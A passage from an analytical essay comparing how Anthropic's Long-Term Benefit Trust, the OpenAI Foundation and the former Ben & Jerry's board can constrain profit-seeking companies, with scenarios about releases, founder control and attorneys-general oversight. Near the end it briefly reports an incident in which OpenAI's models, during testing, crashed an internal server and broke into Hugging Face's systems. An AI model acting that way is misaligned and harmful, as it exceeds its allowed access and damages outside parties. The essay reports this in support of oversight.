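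Reports before the filing put the threshold for overruling the Trust at 85%. If that means 85% of general votes, it is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders have about 61% of general votes, so they would need another 24 percentage points, or about three fifths of everyone else's votes. If employees can supply the missing approval through Class E, the founders have a much easier route.

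The difference matters because the founders would have to persuade many outside investors in public to win an 85% vote. In an employee vote, the voters would work for the founders, and many of them own a great deal of stock. But employees may care more about the company's mission than index fund managers do, so it is unclear which group would defend the Trust better.

### If the trustees want to stop a release

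Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks. The trustees believe it would help terrorists make a biological weapon, but the founders believe the safeguards are good enough.

The trustees have no vote on the release. They can argue with the company and with the directors they elected, and they can replace three of those directors without anyone's permission. But they can't order the directors to vote for a delay, because directors must use their own judgement.

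In a board vote on delaying the release, the Trust can count on at most three directors and the founders can usually count on the three they elect, so the seventh director decides the outcome. If that director backs a delay, the board can order one by four votes to three and can dismiss a chief executive who refuses. If the director sides with the founders, the release goes ahead. The founders also prevail if the seat is empty and the chief executive's power to break ties still applies.

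The founders therefore win unless the seventh director sides with the trustees. The clause that gives the nominating committee a say over that seat is decisive. The trustees have a stronger position if the safety policy requires their approval for the release, but the same board majority could rewrite the policy first.

The board also might not vote at all. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he had not seen an explicit requirement that managers defer to the board on such a decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A determined majority of directors could still step in, but only if they learned of the release early enough.

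### If public shareholders want the Trust gone

Suppose the trustees have replaced several directors, Anthropic has delayed two models, and the share price has halved. Investors then campaign to end the Trust.

Class A holders other than the founders have about 39% of general votes between them, so they can't form a simple majority by themselves. Buyers in the IPO have only about 7%. Amazon and Google have no general votes, though they can complain and have other kinds of influence as suppliers of computing power.

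If the threshold is 85%, any group with more than 15% of the vote can block the campaign, so the founders can do so whether or not the Class F share counts. They have about 61% of the vote if it counts and 22% if only Class A shares count. After giving away 80% of their shares, they would own only about 4.5% of Class A and could no longer block a vote that excluded Class F.

Under the termination clause, the Trust survives as long as the founders want to keep it. Mowshowitz's reading suggests that it would not survive if the founders and most employees agreed with angry investors.

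According to KSL, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public-benefit purpose even if an outsider obtained the Class T share. The mission would then be protected only by the balancing duty, which is weakly enforced.

### If the founders want to change the purpose

Suppose the founders decide that being a PBC has become a burden, and want to turn Anthropic into an ordinary company or replace "the long-term benefit of humanity" with a less demanding purpose.

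The Class F share alone supplies the shareholder majority that Delaware's default rule requires. But the board has to propose the change first, and the founders elect only three of the seven directors, so they need a fourth vote. The Trust can remove any of its own three directors who seem ready to vote with the founders, so the seventh director again has the deciding vote.

Delaware law gives the Trust another defence if the founders try to weaken it. A class of shares gets its own vote on a charter amendment that would worsen its special rights. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so it could normally block an amendment that removed its right to elect directors. An amendment changing the company's purpose would not necessarily trigger this vote, because the Trust would keep that right.

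Anthropic's structure also adds obstacles beyond the default rule. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties, and the Class E shares exist partly to give employees a vote on such protections. The founders therefore can't change the purpose with their 50.1% of general votes alone.

With the employees' support, the founders might be able to make the change by first using the termination clause to end the Trust, then electing directors who would propose it. They would probably win this way, but they would lose if the employees refused. It would be hard to persuade staff who joined because of the words "benefit of humanity" to drop them, though perhaps less hard if the company were in serious trouble.

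### If enough founders leave

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days, so five would have to leave. If only three remain, any two of them could decide how to vote the share.

When the Class F share ends, Class A holders get all the general votes. If nothing else had changed, IPO buyers' share of those votes would rise from about 7% to about 15%. Class A holders could then elect three directors, but the Trust would keep its seats because the Class T share has no expiry date.

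KSL reports that the board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms, so only two or three of the seven directors would face election each year. Companies use this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a bidder has to win elections at more than one annual meeting to replace most of the board. At Anthropic, a bidder could not win a majority of seats this way without also removing the Trust.

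The Trust wins this dispute under the clause that ends Class F. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. Investors could still try to end the Trust by a vote. If the threshold were 85% of all outstanding votes and holders of 90% took part, about 94% of the votes cast would have to favor ending it.

### How the design changed

Under the 2023 plan, the Trust would gain board seats in steps and hold a majority within four years. An earlier version of the charter set the last step for 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had attracted more than that by late 2024, but Trust-appointed directors did not become a majority until April 2026. The delay may have been due to how the charter counted money raised, or to the trustees being slow to choose candidates.

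According to Zinner, the Trust has held its rights to four seats since February 2026. On 14 April, Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given Trust-appointed directors a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, tried to work out which directors the company was counting toward that majority. Anthropic had said that the Trust appointed Hastings and Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, but had not said the same of Liddell. Kingston eventually thought it more likely that the company had counted Daniela Amodei than Liddell. Later, loops counted Liddell by process of elimination.

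Whichever directors made up the majority, it lasted 38 days. Kreps left the board on 22 May, probably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. This left three Trust directors and three others, and the seat was still empty more than four months later. The trustees had the right to nominate a replacement during that time, so investors were not solely responsible for the lost majority.

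In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give its leaders extra votes for the first time. By September it was asking shareholders to approve the plan, which would create a special share for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data company, has a similar share that carries just under half of the votes. On 17 September Anthropic combined the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, which did not affect the Trust's power.

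Anthropic issued the Class F share and authorised Class E immediately before the IPO closed. Until then, preferred investors had one board seat of their own. That seat is now filled by the general vote, so the founders can fill it. The committee's say over the seventh seat may also have been new, because loops's account of the September charter lists four Trust seats and mentions no such condition.

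Anthropic thus gave its founders more power over the board and removed the investors' reserved seat, but the Trust did not gain the influence the investors gave up.

### The designers' case

John Morley, a professor at Yale Law School, helped design the Trust with David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which also advised Anthropic on its IPO. They argued in 2023 that the PBC form allows directors to consider people other than shareholders, but because shareholders still choose the directors, those who want to keep their jobs have a reason to put shareholders first.

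The Trust is meant to fill that gap by giving people with no financial interest the power to appoint and remove directors. The trustees use the same power as any controlling shareholder, so the arrangement requires neither a new kind of board nor a court to measure the benefit to humanity. Directors know they could lose their seats if they sacrifice the mission for profit.

The designers also accepted that the trustees might be wrong. Five people whom nobody else elects could become careless, or could use a company worth more than a trillion dollars for a private project. The termination vote lets shareholders end the Trust, and Anthropic said the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power. This seems a reasonable way to treat an experiment, but it makes the Trust's protection depend on how hard that vote is to win.

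### Objections and replies

Zach Stein-Perlman raised this problem early on, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing the thresholds, and that a few profit-minded investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might easily reach them. The designers answered that shareholders need protection from bad trustees. Amazon and Google's Class N shares now carry no general votes, which is a better reason not to worry about those two companies, but the same worry still applies to the founders.

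Founder control is a more serious objection to the current design, because the Trust was supposed partly to protect the mission from the company's own leaders. If founders and employees can overrule the Trust together, it constrains the founders only when employees don't side with them. In its filing, quoted by KSL, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their votes do protect the Trust from public shareholders, and they have pledged to give away most of their shares.

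Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those returns may reassure investors who fear that founders will waste their money, but they don't measure founders' willingness to turn money down.

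Other critics objected to the secrecy. In October 2026, loops wrote that Anthropic should publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the Trust could choose as directors. A private company has no general duty to publish such contracts, and loops thought a short delay until the IPO would do little harm. The prospectus then revealed much more about how the structure works. Still, Anthropic had been citing the Trust as evidence of its good intentions for three years, while outsiders could not check how easily shareholders could remove it.

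Gadinis pointed out that trustees have to remove directors to get their way, and may not be able to remove a majority. Defenders of the trust can reply that shareholders control ordinary boards in the same way, and that a director who expects to be replaced may listen to the trustees before they act. Trustees can also have informal influence, as they reportedly did over the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such influence works better for slow decisions, such as how much to spend on safety research, than for a release that is two weeks away.

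The trustees' backgrounds worry people who care most about losing control of AI. The original five included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who left in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Kingston noted that the three trustees in office after Bernanke joined covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than alignment, although Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Mowshowitz also sees the Trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety.

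Stubbs has since added scientific expertise, though not in AI alignment. One could also argue that trustees mainly need to judge people and can leave technical questions to the directors they choose. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee for such questions, but when the company filed its prospectus, the committee's members were Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is an AI researcher. Both the trustees and the committee would find it hard to challenge the founders' technical judgement without outside help, so the Trust's new power to request outside reviews is more useful than it sounds.

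Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, and those trustees and their successors have chosen every trustee since. Frazier thought this could help preserve the mission or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. It may do both, since people who share the founders' values are likely to defend those values against investors but may be slow to notice if the founders drift from them.

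## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its agreements with two attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints OpenAI's directors. OpenAI's investors cannot vote to end the Foundation, whereas Anthropic's shareholders can vote to end its Trust. In October 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' elected chief legal officers, that safety would come before profit.

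### Why a charity has to keep its purpose

A charity has no owners. It can charge for services and pay staff, but its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its charter. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Its directors therefore could not give its technology to investors. If they moved it into a business, the charity had to get fair value in return and use that for the same purpose.

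State law makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing a charity's obligations, because donors often have no right to sue and a beneficiary as broad as humanity can't sue for itself. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable property in the state even when the charity was formed elsewhere, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

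To enforce a PBC's balancing duty, shareholders must own enough shares and get past the safe harbour for informed directors. An attorney general can act without owning shares or suffering a financial loss. An attorney general can demand records and ask a court to make directors follow the charity's purpose, return its property or leave the board, but nobody can force an attorney general to sue.

Critics of OpenAI often cite Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its business into a for-profit company in the 1990s. State regulators made it put more than $3 billion into two new foundations. CalMatters' *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent body in the same way. The attorneys general chose instead to keep OpenAI under its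 nonprofit's control. An independent foundation would have had plenty of money and no reason to protect OpenAI, but it would probably have had no control over what OpenAI built.

### The firing of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's directors had already used that control once, in November 2023. The nonprofit then ran a for-profit subsidiary whose investors had a capped claim on profits and could not vote for the board. Their contract included advice to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

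The board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

No investor could legally overrule the board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision to fire Altman only minutes before the public did. But it was able to offer jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. Their departure would have left the board in control of a company with almost no staff. Many of the employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation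 of about $86 billion. Even Sutskever signed the staff's letter.

Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept a board seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair and still holds that position. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, count this as a failure for both investors and safety. The directors nearly wiped out the investors. They also lost ground on safety as they saw it, because Altman stayed, the directors left, and several safety-minded researchers eventually started rival companies.

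That reading assumes the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety, which is disputed. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the firing for the new board, concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, and that it fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety. Gioino reports that former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them.

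If the dispute was mainly about honesty, it is weak evidence of whether a nonprofit board will give up profit for safety. It is still strong evidence that the board's power was limited, because the directors had a clear legal right to fire the chief executive, yet the firing lasted less than a week. They had also told the staff very little about their reasons, and a board that explained itself better might have kept more of their support.

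Public Citizen later wrote to both attorneys general that the nonprofit had been "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business, at least since those events.

### How OpenAI restructured

Next, in December 2024, OpenAI proposed a PBC that the nonprofit would not control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review that October, and coalitions of nonprofits, former employees and academics objected to the plan. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It still rejected much of the criticism, and later that month it told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the nonprofits' petition contained "serious misconceptions".

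Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. OpenAI turned its business into a PBC and removed the cap on investors' profits. In return, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a large block of shares and kept its power over the board.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), special Class N shares give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds them. The Foundation can also remove directors, although the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole". Even if others could also remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

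The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or weaken their rights. It also needs approval to create shares that vote on directors, with a narrow exception for acquisitions and existing share classes. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up the Foundation's Class N shares.

The Foundation also holds ordinary shares, which were worth about $130 billion in October 2025, or 26% of the company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that a tax filing valued these shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. The Foundation had started 2025 with about $14 million.

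The percentage has probably fallen since then. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which included the new money. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers and AI policy advocates who had opposed the restructuring, worked out what would follow if OpenAI had issued new shares for the whole amount:

26% × ($852 billion − $122 billion) ≈ $190 billion

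At a valuation of $852 billion, the Foundation's 22.3% stake is worth about $190 billion. Selling new shares in an IPO would dilute that stake further but would not affect the Class N shares. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire economic stake and still control the board.

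They also argue that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation got a fair price for what it gave up, so a court might order OpenAI to hand over more shares. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, but her announcement does not give its conclusions. California agreed not to object partly because OpenAI had represented that the terms were fair to the nonprofit. If that proved false, Bonta would have good grounds to reopen the matter.

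### The safety terms

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's corporate charter requires directors to consider only the mission and forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important concession the attorneys general won.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee applies the rule. It can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed to give the committee, by contract, an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, but it has not published the contract. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

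The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. In it, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI has not explained how it would decide that a project was close enough.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain compared the terms with what the public knew about OpenAI's conduct. Its verdicts come from critics, and it had to presume compliance on many points because OpenAI had disclosed so little.

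| Term | What OpenAI agreed to | Not For Private Gain's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation appoints the company's directors | Compliant |
| Mission on safety | Directors ignore shareholders' financial interests | Potentially noncompliant, because of the year's safety incidents |
| Stopping releases | The committee can require changes or a halt | Compliant |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free | Potentially noncompliant, with no known staff for oversight |
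| Separate directors | Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Undecided, though Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September met the term |
| Independence | Most company directors are independent, as judged by the company's board | Potentially noncompliant, because most have business ties to OpenAI or its market |
| Public reporting | The company reports on its mission at least once a year | Undecided, with no report yet |
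| Notice | The Foundation warns California before major changes | Presumed compliant |

### What the two states can do

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only once OpenAI has supplied all the important facts. California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

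Bonta would get three weeks' notice of a proposed merger but could not veto it. If he objected, he would have to persuade OpenAI to change the deal or ask a judge to stop it. Three weeks is enough time to file a lawsuit, but not to investigate a complicated deal from scratch. The regular meetings OpenAI promised should help, since its senior managers must be available to his office every quarter and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.

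The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta reserved all his other rights, so he can still use his ordinary powers over charities.

These remedies work better for lasting changes, such as a sale of the company, than for daily decisions. If OpenAI released a model against the committee's orders, the model's answers would spread and could cause harm before a judge had read the complaint.

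### If the committee blocks a model

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on Monday. Staff have judged that its safeguards meet the company's standards, and a rival is about to release something similar. Kolter's committee believes the model would help attackers shut down power grids and orders a halt to the release.

The company should then stop the release. In this position, Anthropic's trustees could only argue or replace directors, whereas OpenAI's committee can block the release directly. Managers can appeal to the company's board, but its directors are not allowed to consider the lost sales. If the directors let the release go ahead anyway, the Foundation could remove them or sue for breach of contract.

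Managers might instead argue that the decision falls outside the committee's powers, because the agreement does not define "safety and security". That argument would be hard to make about power grids, but easier if the committee had objected that a chatbot made lonely people too dependent on it, or that a model would put millions out of work.

The managers' best chance against the committee is probably the Foundation's own board, which could replace the committee's members or reduce its powers. Nine of the board's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The directors would still owe their duty to the mission, and would have to notify California before making a material change to the committee's authority. But the memorandum does not explicitly require notice if they only appoint more agreeable members, so Bonta might not learn of the dispute until the next meeting.

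Employees could also threaten to leave, as they did in 2023, and no agreement with a state can prevent that. But many might hesitate to follow managers who wanted to override a specific warning about power grids.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. But OpenAI has not disclosed how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so they may have been delays that managers were happy to accept.

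### Musk's lawsuit

Kolter gave this testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts Musk's claim at $150 billion.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. The judge and jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether the 2025 restructuring was fair. On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the finding about timing before he could win on either question.

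The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI's IPO, but it does not bind the attorneys general, who were not part of the case. Under California law, the state's attorney general has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable property.

OpenAI's critics also gained new material from the trial, where Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have meant only that the Foundation does not run laboratories. Still, the description was odd because a Foundation committee can stop the company's releases.

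### Other challenges before the IPO

In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, the Economic Security Project announced. The coalition then wrote to the SEC, in a letter that two of its members, Aguilar and Bracy, described in July. They want the SEC to delay the IPO or attach conditions until OpenAI has fully disclosed the risks of its structure.

Unusually for a group that wants the charity to be stronger, they warn investors that OpenAI has obligations its competitors do not, and that a conflict between profit and mission could cost shareholders a lot of money. The SEC can require OpenAI to explain this risk, but it has no general power to decide whether a charity is fulfilling its purpose.

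Aguilar and Bracy also report that Bonta's office, answering a request for records, confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but they don't say what it concerns. A refusal sent to WIRED is less definite, citing laws that protect investigative "and certain other files". *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, says that in September the office announced an investigation into the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

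Most of the other official inquiries have little to do with charity law. Forty-two state attorneys general are examining user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Ten attorneys general, led by Montana's, asked the SEC to look closely at Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, because they worried that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares through pooled investments (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*). The House Oversight Committee (2026) is investigating similar conflicts of interest, including whether executives use charitable money to inflate the value of companies they own shares in.

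### The word "safely"

OpenAI used to describe its mission in its tax returns as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The OpenAI Foundation now describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Critics regard the omission of "safely" as a sign of the company's priorities.

Fried told Gioino that the change was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and its committee can still veto releases. That seems mostly right, since the power to stop a model is a much stronger safeguard than one word on a tax return. Jennings's announcement also still includes "safe development" in the mission.

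On safety questions, directors may consider only the mission, but this rule does not require them to be cautious. In a close case, a director could argue that releasing a powerful medical model early would benefit humanity more than another three months of tests. That argument might be slightly harder to make if the mission included the word "safely".

### One group of people on two boards

Only Kolter and Christiano sit on the Foundation's board without also sitting on the company's, and the 2025 agreement required no more than this. Before Kolter testified about the delays, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Fried argues that the directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023, but he doesn't expect this board, which he says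 Altman selected, to do "anything crazy" soon. He worries about their successors over several decades.

Legally, the overlap between the two boards matters least for safety decisions, because the same people must put the mission first on both. It matters more when the Foundation and the company have different interests. For example, if the company wanted to pay less for something the Foundation owned, nine people would be on both sides of the negotiation. OpenAI must train them every year in their separate duties, but the company's compliance officer helps provide the training.

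The Foundation had ten directors before Christiano joined, and Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

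OpenAI responds that the charity's and the company's interests align. When Taylor announced the restructuring, he argued that the Foundation's shares will be worth more if OpenAI succeeds, giving the Foundation more to spend on good causes (The Chronicle of Philanthropy). Sharing directors also has practical advantages, because directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is building. But OpenAI did not answer a request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

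Taylor's argument works for grants but not for the committee's hardest decisions. The Foundation's stake is worth about $190 billion, so it would lose $9.5 billion if blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by 5%. By comparison, in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. A director who cared only about curing diseases would therefore have a respectable reason to release the model. The Foundation could reduce this conflict without losing any control by selling some of its shares and investing the money elsewhere.

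The committee's lack of staff may be a bigger weakness than the overlap. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation still had no chief executive in September 2026. The committee therefore depends on the company's managers to tell it what is going wrong.

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of their tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". They resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, three days after the models had crashed an internal server, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI later put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation, but has not disclosed whether anyone had told it about the earlier warnings. The committee could have demanded stricter controls if it had known about them, because its authority covers development.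 Its power to halt releases would not have helped, because the models were still in testing.

Christiano's appointment helps with expertise. He joined both the board and the committee, and wrote at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). Someone with that view is unlikely to approve every model without questions, but he has one of the 11 votes on the board that decides who sits on the committee.

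### Whether OpenAI will ask for looser terms

OpenAI's IPO now looks likely to happen in 2027, the year Brockman called "most likely" on 8 December (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*). In September, Altman gave safety and alignment work as the reason for not listing in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). But Dina (2026) had reported in June, in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Both reasons could be true, so the delay is weak evidence that the mission is constraining the company.

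Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement before going public. Investors might pay less for shares in a company that a charity can order to give up profit, especially as they can't vote the charity out. OpenAI has tried to escape the nonprofit's control before, and Fried thinks Altman is "quite effective at getting what he wants".

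On the other hand, private investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion five months after it accepted these terms, so the structure cannot have worried them much. If Bonta agreed to weaken the safety agreement, he would also have to explain why he did so soon after OpenAI's models had broken into another company. He might be more receptive if OpenAI threatened to leave California, since its promise to keep its headquarters there mattered enough to him that the memorandum opens with it.

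OpenAI could also ask for a less conspicuous change than an end to nonprofit control, such as a narrow definition of "safety and security". The Foundation would keep its shares and the committee would keep its formal powers, but those powers would cover fewer decisions. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract that sets out the committee's approval right and to confirm that the right will survive the IPO. If OpenAI does neither before it publicly files its prospectus, investors and the public will have to check the prospectus for the terms of the right and whether it survives.

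## Guardians who can overrule investors: Ben and Jerry's and foundation-controlled companies

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are mission guardians, meaning that investors did not choose them but they can put a company's mission above investors' wishes. Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission likely to cost those investors money. Its guardians avoided open conflict with the company's owner for two decades, then fought the owner in public for more than four years and lost their seats.

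### The board that Unilever accepted

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and sold shares to the state's residents in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen to about half its peak, which attracted buyers. Cohen and a group of investors offered $38 a share to take the company private, but the consumer-goods group Unilever offered $43.60 (van den Hoek, 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*). The board accepted Unilever's offer in April 2000.

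In return, Unilever agreed to an unusual board on which independent directors held nine of the 11 seats. These directors chose their own successors and could lose their seats only if a majority of them agreed. Unilever filled the other two seats, one of them with the chief executive.

The independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finance, operations and everything else. It also appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff ultimately answered, so the directors had no staff of their own to carry out their decisions.

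Some decisions could fall under either side's authority. A licence to sell ice cream abroad, for example, is both an operating contract and a use of the trademark. Van den Hoek points out that the merger agreement gave no guidance on resolving such conflicts and no way to revise the arrangement.

### Two decades of compromise

For the next 20 years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. Ben and Jerry's released flavours supporting Barack Obama and action on climate change. In 2017 it stopped selling two scoops of the same flavour in Australia to protest against the country's refusal to legalise same-sex marriage. These campaigns probably cost Unilever little, since the brand's politics were part of what it had bought.

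In 2008 the chief executive of Ben and Jerry's, a Unilever appointee, proposed closing the company's factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and breach the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. If this account is accurate, the directors made Unilever give up a saving it wanted. But the account comes from the directors' later lawsuit, and Unilever may have had other reasons to change its mind.

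Relations were not always friendly. The directors considered suing Unilever more than once during those years, according to Fried and Reiter.

### The Israeli licence

The businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territory that Israel has controlled since 1967, including the West Bank. In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger could not easily comply, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location.

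On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's agreement when it expired at the end of 2022. It also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that promise against the board's wishes, and the directors told NBC News the same day that the statement did not reflect their position.

Several US states have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger sued for breach of contract, shareholders sued Unilever over its disclosures, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

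Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him ownership of the Israeli business and the right to run it permanently under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. He had been a licensee with 18 months left on his contract when the directors acted.

The directors sued Unilever the next month and settled in December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human-rights and humanitarian groups, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding money and blocking statements about Gaza. They later also accused it of suppressing criticism of Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring them. In June 2025 it stopped giving about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity linked to the board, saying the trustees had resisted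 an audit.

### How the guardians lost their seats

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which listed in Amsterdam, London and New York. Within about a week of the listing, Ben & Jerry's had a new nine-year limit on directors' terms, which counted years already served and so removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left two directors, both linked to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

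Magnum says the changes follow the merger agreement and ordinary corporate practice. It has promised a new board with an independent majority, according to VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. But if Magnum helps choose the new members, they will be less independent than directors who chose their own successors.

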